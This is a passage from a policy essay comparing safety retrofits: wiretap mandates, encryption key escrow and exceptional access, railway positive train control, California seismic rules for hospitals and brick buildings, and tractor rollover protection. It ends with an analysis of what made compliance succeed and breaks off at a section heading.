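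Companies also had to wait for a technical standard. The industry did not publish one until December 1997, less than a year before the original deadline of October 1998, and the FBI wanted extra features, such as the ability to hear what people on a conference call said while the suspect had them on hold. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) required six of the extra features in 1999, an appeals court sent four of them back in 2000, and the FCC reaffirmed all six in April 2002 (Congressional Research Service, *The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*). The FCC also granted hundreds of extensions. The FBI complained about them, but it had supported many of them on the condition that companies first upgraded the areas that mattered most to the police.

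The resistance to CALEA was partly justified. Companies could not install equipment before anyone had agreed what it should do, and privacy groups had reason to question whether the FBI was asking for more than Congress had granted. The early cost estimates look more like bargaining. The FBI could not show the auditors how much surveillance it had lost. An industry representative pointed out that the government had never used its power to take a company to court. Local police explained that they didn't bother to get a court order when they knew the company couldn't carry it out.

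By 2006 almost 90% of wiretaps were on mobile phones, and the three mobile companies the auditors interviewed had only newer switches, all of them compliant. Much of the compliance therefore came from the rule for new equipment, because customers moved to new technology faster than landline companies modified their old equipment.

Customers were also moving their calls to the internet, which CALEA had excluded. In 2005 the FCC extended the law to broadband providers and to internet telephone services that connect with the ordinary phone network, arguing that they were replacing services the law already covered. Providers had until May 2007 to comply, at their own expense. Universities and other groups sued, but the D.C. Circuit (2006), a federal appeals court, upheld the extension. A dissenting judge wrote that the FCC "apparently forgot to read the words of the statute", according to CBS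 News' *White House Wins Wiretap Appeal*. Senator Patrick Leahy, the law's main sponsor, also thought the FCC had stretched it too far. The internet companies had a good legal argument, but permanently exempting their services would have left police with a wiretap law for a network that people were abandoning.

### The Clipper chip

CALEA gave police access to calls, but not to calls that customers had encrypted themselves. In April 1993 the Clinton administration had proposed a solution to that problem, a government-designed chip called Clipper that would encrypt telephone calls while keeping a spare key for the police. This arrangement is known as key escrow. It worked as follows:

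1. Each chip contained its own secret key. Two federal agencies each held one part of a copy, so neither could use it alone.
2. When two people made a secure call, their telephones agreed on a new key for that call.
3. The chip sent the call's key along with the call, locked with the chip's own key, together with a number identifying the chip.
4. Police with legal authority for a wiretap recorded all this, read the chip's number and asked both agencies for their parts of its key.
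5. By combining the parts, the police could unlock the call's key and then listen to the call.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a design flaw that could let people use the chip's encryption while preventing police from decrypting their calls. The National Security Agency had kept the encryption method secret, so few outsiders had been able to examine the system.

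Nobody was required to buy Clipper. The government hoped that its own orders would create a market, but private customers had little reason to choose a telephone whose keys the government held, and foreign customers had even less. People could also download free encryption software that had no spare key. By 1996 the government had given up on the chip, which was easy because almost nobody owned one and no other products depended on it. If Blaze had found the flaw after ten years of sales, the government might have had to replace chips in millions of telephones or accept that its access was unreliable. Nvidia, which makes AI chips, has since cited Clipper as a warning against compulsory off switches in its own products.

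### Why security researchers oppose exceptional access

Clipper was an early form of exceptional access, a built-in means for authorities to read encrypted communications, which critics call a backdoor. Demand for such access returned in the 2010s, when messaging apps with end-to-end encryption became popular. In these apps, only the participants' devices hold the keys, so the company running the service cannot read the messages or hand them over.

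*Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson, Bellovin et al., 2015) argues against exceptional access. Its fifteen contributors included Blaze and several inventors of modern cryptography. The argument starts from the fact that police can read an encrypted message only if somebody outside the conversation can obtain a key or change the software. This is true by definition, and supporters of exceptional access accept it.

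The next premise is that an outside key has to last. Many messaging apps delete keys soon after use, a practice called forward secrecy. If an app changes its key every day, a thief who steals one key can read one day of messages. If police need to be able to read any message from the past three years, someone must keep a means of unlocking all of them, and a thief who steals it can read all three years of messages. The premise is strong for systems that must open old messages, but weaker for a wiretap that starts only after a court order.

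Abelson and colleagues also argue that exceptional access makes systems more complicated, and that complicated systems have more flaws. A messaging service would have to check police requests from many places, deliver the right messages and hide all this from the suspect. That secrecy would make the system harder for outsiders to test. Clipper supports this premise, because one outside researcher found a problem that its designers had missed.

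Another premise is that a store of keys attracts attackers. The keys to a popular service would unlock many people's messages rather than one person's, which would justify years of effort by a foreign intelligence agency. In 2015 the US government discovered that hackers had stolen personal records on more than 21 million people from its personnel office, so Abelson and colleagues had reason to doubt that the government could protect such a store.

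Finally, they ask which governments would have access. A company that builds a way in for American or British police will find it harder to refuse China or Russia, since it can no longer say it is unable to comply. This premise is about politics, so it is less certain than the technical ones. Companies do refuse some governments, but sometimes have to leave the country to do so.

Together these premises make a good case that exceptional access would increase the risk to ordinary users, but they do not show by how much. That depends on the design of the access system, and Abelson and colleagues complained that governments had not published one detailed enough to examine.

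Some later proposals try to avoid the weakest points. In 2018 Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, two technical officials at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, suggested that a messaging company could secretly add the police to a suspect's conversation as an extra member. Nobody would need to store keys to old messages, but the app would have to hide the extra member, so users could no longer trust it to show who was in a conversation. Anyone who gained control of the company's system could also add themselves to a chat. Ray Ozzie, a former Microsoft executive, proposed a system for unlocking phones that would work only when police physically had the phone. This would make mass surveillance much harder, but the phone's maker would still have to protect a very valuable key while using it for thousands of police requests.

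### The case made by police and child protection bodies

Police argue that encryption has removed a power that courts have long been able to grant. In November 2026 a British government spokesperson said that a judge can authorise a search of a criminal's home, parcel or car, and argued that "the online world is no different" (Martin, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, 2026). For some crimes, such as a conspiracy planned entirely by message, the messages may be the best evidence or the only warning.

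Police can search one house without weakening the locks on every other house, but people disagree about whether police could read one person's encrypted messages without weakening everyone else's encryption. Still, the comparison with a house search shows that police are not necessarily asking for a new legal power. They still need a warrant, and many people who oppose exceptional access would accept the same search if it were technically safe.

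Child protection bodies have an additional concern, because they rely on companies to find crimes that nobody has reported. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for reports of such crimes, received about 36 million reports in 2023. Most came from companies that had found images or videos on their own services, often by comparing files with known abuse material. A company cannot do this on its servers if it cannot read what its users send. The center had warned that it could lose more than half of its reports if large services adopted end-to-end encryption.

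The number of reports overstates the number of separate crimes. Facebook found that copies of six videos made up more than half of the child exploitation content it reported in two months of 2020, though it was then planning to encrypt its messages and so had an interest in publishing the figure. But a single report can lead police to a child who is still being abused, and the victim of a widely shared video is harmed each time somebody sends it. Letting police read one suspect's messages under a warrant would not restore this kind of detection, which requires checking everyone's files.

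Police have sometimes exaggerated their difficulties. The FBI claimed that in 2017 it had been unable to open nearly 7,800 phones and other devices, then admitted in 2018 that it had counted some of them more than once. The Washington Post reported that the true number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000, which is still a lot of investigations. Police can often use other evidence, such as location records and backups, or hack a suspect's device. In 2020 French and Dutch police broke into EncroChat, an encrypted phone service popular with criminals, which led to thousands of arrests across Europe. But hacking is expensive, small police forces often cannot do it, and it depends on flaws that the manufacturer has not yet fixed.

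### Athens and Salt Typhoon

Two intrusions into telephone networks provide evidence about what happens to surveillance systems after companies install them. Both involved equipment for lawful wiretaps rather than a backdoor in end-to-end encryption.

In 2004 and 2005, intruders tapped about 100 mobile phones on Vodafone's network in Greece, including those of the prime minister and several other ministers. *The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) explains how they did it. Vodafone's Ericsson switches contained software for lawful interception, and the intruders secretly added a program that used it to copy calls to a set of prepaid phones. Vodafone had not bought the separate system that normally handles police requests and records them, so the network could intercept calls but lacked the usual means of checking who was doing so. Engineers found the program only after it interfered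 with the delivery of some text messages.

These facts are well established, but it is not certain who the intruders were. Greek investigators suspected American intelligence, and in 2015 Greece issued an arrest warrant for a man it believed to be a CIA officer, but no court has convicted anyone. It is also unclear whether the intruders needed the built-in software. They understood the switches well enough that they might have written their own, although that would have taken more work and given them more chances to make mistakes.

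A group of hackers known as Salt Typhoon broke into several large American telephone and internet companies. The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, confirmed in November 2024 that the group worked for China. The hackers had stolen customers' call records and intercepted the communications of a small number of people, mainly in government and politics. They had also copied information that law enforcement had requested under court orders, which could help a foreign agency learn which of its spies the FBI was watching.

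The public evidence does not establish that CALEA let the Salt Typhoon hackers in, though critics of exceptional access often blame it. An advisory from American and allied agencies in August 2025 described break-ins through known flaws in routers and other network equipment. Those flaws would have existed without any wiretap law. Salt Typhoon does support the narrower claim that wiretap systems are attractive targets and that large companies have failed to protect them. In December 2024 a CISA official advised Americans to use encrypted messaging, which the FBI had spent years seeking a way to access.

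CALEA also requires telephone companies to ensure that only authorised people can intercept communications on their premises. In January 2025 the FCC ruled that this clause obliged them to secure their networks against intruders. The industry objected, and the FCC withdrew the ruling that November. The companies had accepted the wiretap function, but the government mostly let them decide how well to protect it.

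### Apple and the FBI

In February 2016 a federal magistrate ordered Apple to help the FBI open an iPhone owned by the employer of Syed Rizwan Farook, who with his wife had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The phone might erase its data after ten wrong passcodes, and it imposed increasing delays between guesses. The FBI wanted Apple to write a version of the phone's software without these protections.

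A four-digit passcode has 10,000 possible values. If the phone takes 80 milliseconds to check each guess, a computer can try them all in about 13 minutes (10,000 × 0.08 = 800 seconds). The delays and the erase function therefore provided most of the phone's protection.

Apple estimated that the job would take six to ten people two to four weeks, a trivial effort for such a large company. It argued instead that the software would be dangerous if it leaked, that police would ask to use it on many more phones, and that a court should not force a company to weaken its own product. The FBI replied that it was asking about only one phone and that Apple could keep the software on its own premises. Both sides had a point. The software would not have given anyone remote access to other phones, but local prosecutors already had hundreds of phones they wanted opened, so Apple would have had to maintain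 and guard the tool for years.

In March the FBI withdrew its request because an outside company had found a way to open the phone. No higher court ruled on the order. In 2018 the Justice Department's inspector general reported that an FBI unit had asked some of its outside contractors for help only shortly before the government went to court, and that one of them was already close to a solution. The FBI's claim that only Apple could help was wrong, although the inspector general did not find that officials had knowingly misled the court. Apple's resistance was reasonable in this case, since the phone could be searched without requiring Apple to create the tool.

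### The British order to Apple

The British government asked for something broader. Apple normally holds the keys to the data that customers store in iCloud, its online storage service, and can give that data to police who have a warrant. Customers can turn on Advanced Data Protection, which keeps the keys to most of this data on their own devices. The feature covers backups, photos and notes, but not email, contacts or calendars.

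In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that Britain had secretly ordered Apple to keep the ability to read this data for customers worldwide. The order was a technical capability notice under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. Such a notice obliges a company to maintain the means of carrying out warrants, which can include removing encryption that the company has applied. It does not itself authorise surveillance, as Keenan and Basri (2026) explain in *The Ticker Tape*. The company needs the government's permission to reveal that it has received a notice.

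Apple stopped offering the feature in Britain that month and challenged the order before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears surveillance cases. American officials also objected, and in August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. In October the Financial Times reported that Britain had issued a second order in September, covering only British users. Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* points out that it is unclear whether this means residents, citizens or anyone in the country. Apple's first case ended because of a "change of circumstances", and Apple brought a second in July 2026 against the narrower order (Constantin, *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order*, 2026).

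For almost two years, the government refused to confirm or deny that the notice existed. On November 19, 2026, the tribunal rejected the government's argument that confirmation would harm national security, and confirmed that Apple had received the notice. The tribunal had concluded that newspaper reports quoting government sources were based on authorised briefings, so confirmation would tell hostile states little new, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). The tribunal did not publish the notice's contents or decide whether it was lawful. The parties expect to agree on arrangements for a full hearing in the first half of 2027 (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026).

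The government said that Apple had helped the police for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". Apple says it has never built a backdoor or master key and never will. Both statements can be true, because Apple can keep the ability to help by not offering the stronger encryption. Martin reports that Apple appears to have complied in this way. As of November 21, new British users could not turn on the stronger encryption. Those who already had it would eventually have to turn it off to keep using iCloud, but Apple had set no deadline. Customers elsewhere were unaffected.

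As *Keys Under Doormats* would predict, the order left British users with less protection if someone breaks into Apple's systems. It is harder to judge what the police gained. Criminals can store their data elsewhere, although Levy and Robinson argued that not all of them would switch services just because a means of access had become known. The government has published no estimate of how many investigations the feature had obstructed, so outsiders cannot check its claim of necessity, just as they often cannot check industry's warnings about cost.

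### Safety on both sides

A requirement for exceptional access can be justified only if the harm it prevents is greater than the harm it creates. Write B for the harm that police could prevent each year by reading the messages, q for the yearly probability that somebody steals or abuses the means of access, and H for the damage this would do. Ignoring the cost of building the system, the requirement makes people safer overall when

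B > q × H

Suppose access would prevent $1 billion of harm a year, and a serious breach would do $200 billion of damage. The requirement would then be worthwhile only if the chance of a breach were below 0.5% a year, or about one breach in 200 years. These figures are invented, and nobody has reliable ones. Engineers cannot measure the chance of a breach in a system that does not exist, and even in a working system the owner may not notice a breach for months, as happened in Athens. Many of the harms are also hard to express in money, such as the abuse of a child or the exposure of a dissident to a hostile government.

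Safety devices can also have harmful side effects. Diesel filters raised nitrogen dioxide emissions, but a catalyst on newer trucks brought them down again without letting the soot back out. A chip card makes counterfeiting harder without making it easier for anyone to read the customer's statement. With exceptional access, the benefit and the hazard both come from the ability to read messages without their writers' consent. Engineers can restrict who uses that ability and keep better records, but they cannot remove the hazard without also removing the access the police asked for.

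## What separated retrofits that worked from those that stalled?

Exceptional access stalled largely because many specialists thought the fix itself was dangerous. Few people say automatic train brakes or stronger hospital walls are dangerous, yet owners have finished some of these retrofits and put off others for decades. Four more cases help explain why, because each has a close counterpart that turned out differently.

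### Automatic braking on American railways

Positive train control (PTC) brakes a train when its driver speeds or is about to pass a stop signal. Equipment beside the track sends the train's speed and distance limits to an onboard computer, which takes over if the driver does not obey them. The NTSB (2021), the US board that investigates transport accidents, called for such systems for more than 50 years. But in 2004 the safety regulator, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), told Congress that PTC would cost more than its direct safety benefits were worth, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)*.

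On September 12, 2008, a commuter train hit a freight train in the Chatsworth district of Los Angeles, killing 25 people. Investigators believe the driver missed a red signal while texting. A law requiring PTC took effect 34 days later. It gave railroads until the end of 2015 to install PTC on lines with regular passenger trains and on busy freight lines that carried the most toxic chemicals.

The economics were still poor. In 2009 the FRA estimated that PTC would cost over $10 billion to install and $850 million a year to maintain, and would prevent about $90 million of accident losses a year. Maintenance alone would cost about nine times the safety benefit. About 95% of deaths on American railways involve trespassers or level crossings, where PTC does not help. The FRA also projected $4 billion a year in business benefits, such as more trains on the same track, but these required a more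 advanced system. The Congressional Research Service explains that railroads chose the simpler one partly because they had a deadline to meet.

The railroads had a stronger case for needing more time. Congress had ordered a system that did not yet exist in the required form, and the Association of American Railroads says each company had to develop one "from scratch". Trains also run on other companies' tracks, so the equipment of 41 railroads had to work together. In 2015 Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that most railroads they interviewed needed one to five more years, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *GAO Report Confirms Need for Positive Train Control Deadline Extension*. The GAO also criticised the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) for not monitoring each railroad's progress closely enough.

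That autumn, Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, said it would suspend its national network by mid-December, and the freight company BNSF warned of a possible shutdown. The FRA could fine a railroad up to $25,000 a day for each violation, but a chemical industry group estimated that a shutdown would cost the economy $30 billion, according to Roll Call's *Railroad Shutoff Threats Complicate Train Technology Deadline* (2015). The FRA refused to propose an extension, but in October Congress extended the deadline to the end of 2018, with up to two more years for railroads that had installed all their hardware and acquired their radio frequencies by then.

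On December 29, 2020, two days before the last deadline, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that PTC was operating on all 57,536 required miles. Freight railroads had spent nearly $11.5 billion and commuter railroads $4 billion, with $3.4 billion of federal grants and loans, according to Mass Transit's *FRA* (2020). The railroads' spending comes to about $270,000 a mile.

The effect on safety is harder to measure, because the accidents PTC prevents are rare. The FRA estimated that PTC could have saved an average of seven lives a year between 1987 and 1997, so a few years without a disaster could be luck. *Rail Safety and Opportunities for Progress* credits PTC with helping to reduce the most catastrophic accidents, though the overall accident rate was falling for other reasons too. The delay did cause harm, as people died in Amtrak crashes in December 2017 and February 2018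 on lines where railroads were installing PTC but had not yet switched it on.

### California's hospitals

California has required new hospitals to withstand earthquakes since the early 1970s. After the 1994 Northridge earthquake, the state set two standards for existing hospitals. Their buildings had to be able to stay standing in a major earthquake by 2008 and to keep working after one by 2030. The second standard includes being able to run for 72 hours after the earthquake, according to Fresnoland, a local news outlet.

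The legislature repeatedly postponed the first deadline. Some hospitals got until 2013, then 2020, and a 2018 law gave those building replacements until 2025. *Changes to Seismic Safety Law*, from the state's health care access department (HCAI), lists 17 laws between 2000 and 2024 that changed the programme, though not all moved a deadline. Nearly every hospital had met the first standard by 2025, about 17 years after the original deadline.

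Progress on the second standard has been much slower. Only 38% of hospitals met it in 2025, according to the California Hospital Association's *California's Hospital Seismic Standards* (2025). The association puts the cost of finishing at more than $100 billion. It says that permits, financing and construction can take over ten years, that the pandemic delayed hospitals by at least three, and that the law will force any hospital that misses the deadline to close. A 2019 RAND study, paid for by the association, put the cost at $34 billion to $143 billion. RAND's average was $92 million a building. KFF Health News' *California Hospitals Scramble on Earthquake Retrofits as State Limits Extensions* counted 674 buildings that fell short, so at that average the total would come to about $62 billion.

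Nurses' unions reply that hospitals have had 30 years and that most can afford the work. The financial figures support each side, depending on the hospital. In early 2024, the most profitable quarter of California's hospitals had a net margin of 13%, while the least profitable quarter had a net margin of −5%. Extending the deadline for every hospital would therefore have given more time to many that could pay.

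The legislature passed such an extension in 2024 without a "no" vote, according to the California Hospital Association's *2024 Legislative Scorecard*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and signed a narrower law, which lets small, rural and some other hospitals apply for up to three more years if they submit a plan with milestones. HCAI's *Seismic Compliance Deadlines for GAC Hospitals*, dated August 2026, still lists January 1, 2030 as the general deadline and lists January 1, 2033 for hospitals with an approved delay.

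A firm deadline pushed one small California hospital to retrofit and another towards closure. In 2022 Newsom vetoed a bill that would have given Alameda Hospital, near San Francisco, its own extension. The hospital's owners then used local property tax money to back a loan, and they expect to finish a $25 million retrofit in 2027. In Santa Paula, north-west of Los Angeles, Ventura County has no money to replace a hospital that will not meet the standard, so it plans to close the hospital. Residents object that the county's proposed alternative has no emergency room, as Orozco (2026) reports in *Santa Paula Hospital will close with no plans for a replacement*. The hospital association says all hospitals now meet the first standard. If this one does, the town will go without emergency care in ordinary years to avoid losing it after a rare earthquake.

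### California's brick buildings

Brick buildings without steel reinforcement can shed their walls in an earthquake and kill people inside or on the pavement. A 1986 law required 365 Californian cities and counties to list theirs and adopt a programme to reduce the danger, but let each choose the type. Some ordered owners to strengthen the buildings, some asked them to, and some only sent a letter. The California Seismic Safety Commission's *Status of the Unreinforced Masonry Building Law* (2006) reports what had happened about 16 years after most programmes began:

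| Local programme | Buildings | Retrofitted | Demolished | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 19,043 | 70% | 17% | 87% |
| Voluntary | 1,269 | 16% | 8% | 24% |
| Notice only | 1,487 | 7% | 6% | 13% |
| Other types | 3,737 | 15% | 11% | 26% |
| None | 409 | 4% | 27% | 31% |

The retrofit column is a better guide to what the programmes achieved than the last column, and its figure for mandatory programmes is more than four times that for voluntary ones. In the last column, the figure for no programme (31%) is higher than the one for sending letters, but most of that 31% is demolitions, and owners may demolish a building simply to redevelop the site.

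Cities chose their own programmes, so other differences between them may have affected the results. A city with high rents, for example, may have found it easier to impose a mandate, and its owners may also have been readier to invest. The California Seismic Safety Commission warns about such local differences. Fewer than half of the places it surveyed in 2006 replied, so it used older figures for many others. Still, differences in rent would need to have a very large effect to explain a gap of 54 percentage points.

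Strengthening the buildings was expected to cost around $4 billion, or about $150,000 for an average building of 10,000 square feet. The commission wanted the state to require it everywhere. When the commission raised the idea after an earthquake in December 2003, the governor's office and senior legislators showed little enthusiasm, according to the Los Angeles Times (2004).

### Rollover bars on tractors

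A tractor that tips over can crush its driver. A steel frame or strong cab prevents this by keeping a space around the seat, provided the driver wears a seat belt. A study cited by the CDC, the US public health agency, found that 40% of 250 people in rollovers without this protection died, compared with one of 61 people on protected tractors. That person was not wearing a seat belt.

Sweden required rollover protection on new tractors from 1959 and introduced rules for old ones in 1965 and 1983. The share of tractors with protection rose from 6% in 1957–1964 to 93% in 1986–1990, and annual rollover deaths fell from 12 to 0.2 per 100,000 tractors (Lee, Springfeldt and Thorson, *Sweden's Thirty-year Experience with Tractor Rollovers*).

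The American death rates give a rough check on that result. If 40% of unprotected drivers and 2% of protected ones die when their tractors roll over, the average risk of death in a rollover falls by 88%, from about 38% when 6% of tractors have protection to under 5% when 93% do. The frames could therefore account for most of the Swedish improvement. The rest may have come from fewer rollovers per tractor, perhaps because farmers with several tractors used each one less.

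Lee and colleagues report that the number of tractors in Sweden also rose by 275% over the period, and the new ones came with protection. If every early tractor had stayed in use unchanged, the additional ones would have raised the protected share to about 75%. Scrapping and the rules for old tractors raised it from there to 93%, which by the same arithmetic cut the average risk of death in a rollover from about 11% to under 5%.

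American manufacturers made rollover frames standard only in the mid-1980s, under a voluntary agreement. The federal workplace rule covers employee-driven tractors built after October 1976, which leaves out older machines and farmers who drive their own. About half of the country's 4.8 million farm tractors still lack protection, according to Penn State Extension's *Rollover Protection for Farm Tractor Operators*. CDC had earlier estimated that 2,800 people would die over the roughly 31 years it would take for unprotected tractors to go out of use. That averages 90 deaths a year, or about 1.9 per 100,000 of today's tractors, nearly ten times the Swedish rate of the late 1980s.

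Since 2017, a national rebate programme has paid most of the cost of retrofitting tractors with rollover protection frames. Farmers have paid an average of $391 each, but only a little over 2,000 tractors had received frames when UNMC published *Rollover Protection Structures can prevent injury/death due to tractor rollovers*, less than 0.1% of those without them. Including the rebate of about $750, each retrofit costs around $1,140. At that price, frames for 2.4 million tractors would cost $2.7 billion, less than a fifth of what railroads spent on positive train control (PTC) to prevent far fewer deaths. The true figure would be higher, because many tractors from before 1971 have no ready-made frame.

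Leaving the choice to farmers is easier to defend than leaving it to coal plant owners, because the farmer who would pay for the frame is often the person it would protect. This argument does not cover employees or children who drive an old tractor.

### The cases side by side

A retrofit succeeds if owners install it and it reduces the harm it was meant to reduce. The results below include figures for installation and harm reduction where they exist. Costs are low if they are less than about a tenth of the asset's value and high if they exceed half. A dash marks a lack of evidence. Exceptional access does not belong in the comparison because people disagree about whether it would reduce harm at all.

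| Retrofit | Cost relative to asset | Who paid | Lost use after the date? | Parties | Fix proven at the start? | Easy to inspect? | Did compliers defend the rule? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrubbers on exempt coal plants | High | Owners | No date | Hundreds of plants | Yes | No | – | Over 40% of 1977 boilers still running in 2018 |
| Acid Rain Program | Varied | Owners, with free allowances | No, paid per ton | Hundreds of plants | Yes | Yes | – | Helped to cut emissions |
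| Devices on California's used cars | Low | Owners | Mostly no | Millions | No | No | No | Mostly withdrawn; weak cuts |
| Filters or newer trucks, Port of Oakland | Medium to high | Owners and grants | Yes | Thousands | Yes | Yes | – | 99% had filters; black carbon down 76% |
| Filters, statewide | Medium to high | Mainly owners | Weakly enforced | 260,000 trucks | Yes | No | Yes, in court | Most complied by 2013 |
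| German diesel software, compulsory | Low | Makers | Possible | Millions | Partly | Yes | – | 91% updated |
| German diesel software, voluntary | Low | Makers | No | Millions | Partly | Yes | – | 77% updated |
| German diesel catalysts | Medium | Disputed | No | Millions | Partly | Yes | – | Little agreement; uptake unknown |
| Chip cards | Low | Banks and shops | No, paid for fraud | Millions | Yes | Yes | – | Counterfeits down 87% in upgraded shops |
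| LIBOR contracts | Low | Both sides | Yes | Very many | Partly | Yes | – | Finished |
| Banks' new encryption | Unknown | Banks | Not yet | Thousands | Recently | No | – | Under way |
| Wiretap functions | Low | Government and companies | No | Many companies | No | Partly | No | 39% of older switches at five companies |
| PTC | Medium | Railroads, with federal help | Fines; railroads threatened to stop | 41 | No | Yes | No | 100%, five years late |
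| Hospitals, to stay standing | Medium to high | Hospitals | Yes, but postponed | About 400 | Yes | Yes | No | Nearly all, about 17 years late |
| Hospitals, to keep working | High | Hospitals, small grants | Yes, from 2030 | About 400 | Yes | Yes | No | 38% by 2025 |
| Brick buildings, mandatory | Medium | Owners | Varied by city | 19,043 buildings | Yes | Yes | – | 70% retrofitted |
| Brick buildings, voluntary | Medium | Owners, some incentives | No | 1,269 buildings | Yes | Yes | – | 16% retrofitted |
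| Old tractors, Sweden | Medium | – | In law | Most farms | Yes | Yes | – | 93% of all tractors; deaths down 98% |
| Old tractors, US | Medium | Owners, some rebates | No | 2.4 million tractors | Yes | Yes | – | About half unprotected |

The best predictor of whether a retrofit worked is whether owners who missed the deadline faced a consequence that someone was willing to impose. Ease of inspection is the second-best predictor, mainly because it makes that consequence believable. Having a proven fix predicts whether owners finish on time better than it predicts whether they finish at all. Support from firms that have already complied can protect a rule, but only in some industries. The number of parties, the cost and who pays are weaker predictors than you might expect from the arguments about them.

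### A consequence that somebody will impose

The brick buildings give the clearest comparison because the buildings and the state law were the same, and the main difference was whether owners had to act. The German software updates were free whether or not they were compulsory, but the compulsory ones still reached more cars.

Hospital retrofits stalled even though state law has made closure the penalty for missing the deadline since 1994. Closing a hospital harms its patients, so legislators kept postponing the date. The railroads exploited the same weakness in 2015, when they used the penalty for missing their deadline to threaten everyone who depended on trains.

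Such a threat is more believable when more owners have already complied. If 10% of a port's trucks lack filters and the port turns them away, the others can carry all the freight by making 11% more trips (1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.11). If 62% of hospitals fail a standard and close, the rest would have to treat about 2.6 times as many patients (1 ÷ 0.38), assuming all hospitals are the same size. A phase-in that gets most owners to comply early therefore makes the final deadline easier to enforce. The 2015 railway extension worked partly this way, because a railroad could get the last two years only if it installed its hardware first.

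A retrofit rule can penalize owners who don't comply without making them give up the asset. Under the chip-card rule and the Acid Rain Program, owners who did not upgrade paid more, so nobody had to decide whether the public could manage without a particular shop or plant.

### Inspection

California's experience with truck filters suggests that inspection improves compliance. The same agency required the filters at the Port of Oakland, which had checkpoints, and across the state, which did not. Compliance was more complete at the port, though the port also had grants and fewer truck owners.

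Making violations easy to see achieves little if nobody acts on them. California required owners of unreinforced brick buildings to post a warning sign at the entrance, where any passer-by could check for it. Before 2004 the law carried no penalty, and owners had posted signs on only 276 buildings, about 1% of the total. After the legislature added penalties, the number rose to 758 by 2006, still only 3%. Most owners evidently still did not expect anyone to check.

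### Fixes that were not ready

Positive train control (PTC) and the Oakland diesel filters both required owners to add expensive equipment to existing vehicles, and regulators could check whether they had done so. Truck owners could buy an approved filter before their deadline, but railroads had to develop their system first and finished five years late. Telephone companies were also delayed because they had to develop the technology to make their networks compatible with wiretaps.

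A device proven on new equipment may not work on old equipment, as California learned from its crankcase devices. Sweden avoided much of this risk with tractors because farmers had used protection on new models for six years before the first rule for old ones.

Retrofits can run late even when the fix is proven. Money and politics delayed hospital retrofits, although engineers have known for decades how to strengthen the buildings. But a proven fix removes the most legitimate reason for an extension, so regulators can be stricter about the deadline.

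### Parties, cost and payment

Under Olson's theory, 41 railroads should be able to resist a retrofit better than millions of tractor owners, and the railroads did win an extension. But they also completed the retrofit, while most American owners of unprotected tractors were never required to do one. Sweden also had many tractor owners and got a very different result, so a large number of owners does not make a retrofit impossible.

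The number of separate agreements may matter more than the number of owners. A single standard amendment covered many LIBOR derivatives, while many bonds needed an act of Congress. Positive train control (PTC) involved only 41 companies, but they were hard to coordinate because each railroad's equipment had to communicate with the others'.

Comparing the two hospital standards comes closest to isolating the effect of cost, because the same regulator applied both to the same owners. Nearly all hospitals have met the first standard, and 38% had met the more demanding second one by 2025. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the second standard's deadline is still three years away. In other cases, cheap retrofits stalled and an expensive one succeeded. California gave up on most of its $35 car devices, and American farmers have mostly not installed frames that cost about $1,140, while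 railroads finished a system that cost over $15 billion.

Cost matters more when an owner cannot raise the money. PTC equipment costs about $55,000 per locomotive, which is little compared with the $2 million price of a new locomotive but a lot for small railroads running used ones worth $75,000. The FRA therefore gave small railroads until 2020 to install it and exempted some of their short trips. Such relief is easier to justify than a general extension because it is based on what the owner can afford and leaves the main rule in place.

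Paying owners to comply helps a little. Eight Californian cities that offered financial incentives with voluntary programmes had an average retrofit rate of 20%, compared with 14% in 31 places that did not. This six-point difference is much smaller than the 54-point gap between mandatory and voluntary programmes. Offering money can also delay compliance, as when telephone companies waited for federal payments before switching on their wiretap software. Funding seems to work best alongside an obligation, as in Oakland. An obligation without funding can lead to closure when the owner is poor, as in Santa Paula.

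### When firms that complied defend the rule

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), political scientist Patashnik studied what happens to major American reforms after they pass. He argues that lasting reforms break up the old arrangement of interests around a policy and create a new one. Steven Kelman, who ran one of the reforms in the book, concludes in *How to sustain reforms* (2008) that reforms last best when they change institutions or the way policy is made.

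The California truckers who sued to stop their competitors' extensions fit this argument. Regulators could not easily have arranged more committed allies.

But compliance did not divide the railroads or the hospitals in the same way. In 2013 an FRA official named BNSF and Amtrak among four railroads that might meet the original deadline, yet in 2015 both warned of shutdowns. A trucker who complies competes with truckers who have not, but a railroad that complies still needs other railroads to be ready, because they run trains on each other's track. Hospital systems supported the 2024 extension, while labour unions opposed it. Many systems own both buildings that meet the standard and buildings that do not, and a hospital gains few patients when a distant one closes.

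Patashnik's example of a failed reform resembles California's first car retrofit. In 1988 Congress expanded Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, and immediately charged them premiums for benefits they would receive later. Their protests led Congress to repeal the expansion, as the IBM Center for The Business of Government recounts. California's car owners also paid immediately for cleaner air that would come later and benefit everyone, including people who had not paid.

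His argument about institutions fits LIBOR and the hospitals. Regulators ended LIBOR itself, so later lobbying could not have persuaded a bank to keep using it. California's legislature kept the power to move each hospital deadline, and the same association returned to ask for more time. The 2024 law gave HCAI part of that power, under published conditions, which may make further delays harder to get.

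A strengthened wall stays strong even if the legislature later repeals the rule, whereas most of the reforms Patashnik studied, such as tax reform, can unravel at any time. Political support for a retrofit therefore matters most during the phase-in. Afterwards, former opponents may even take credit. The railroad association that represented companies seeking delay now calls PTC "a critical safety technology". Systems that need constant upkeep are less sure to last. GAO's *Commuter Rail* (2024) found that PTC took up a median of about 4% of operating costs at 17 commuter railroads, and 15 of them expected the cost to rise.

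### How far the comparison can be trusted

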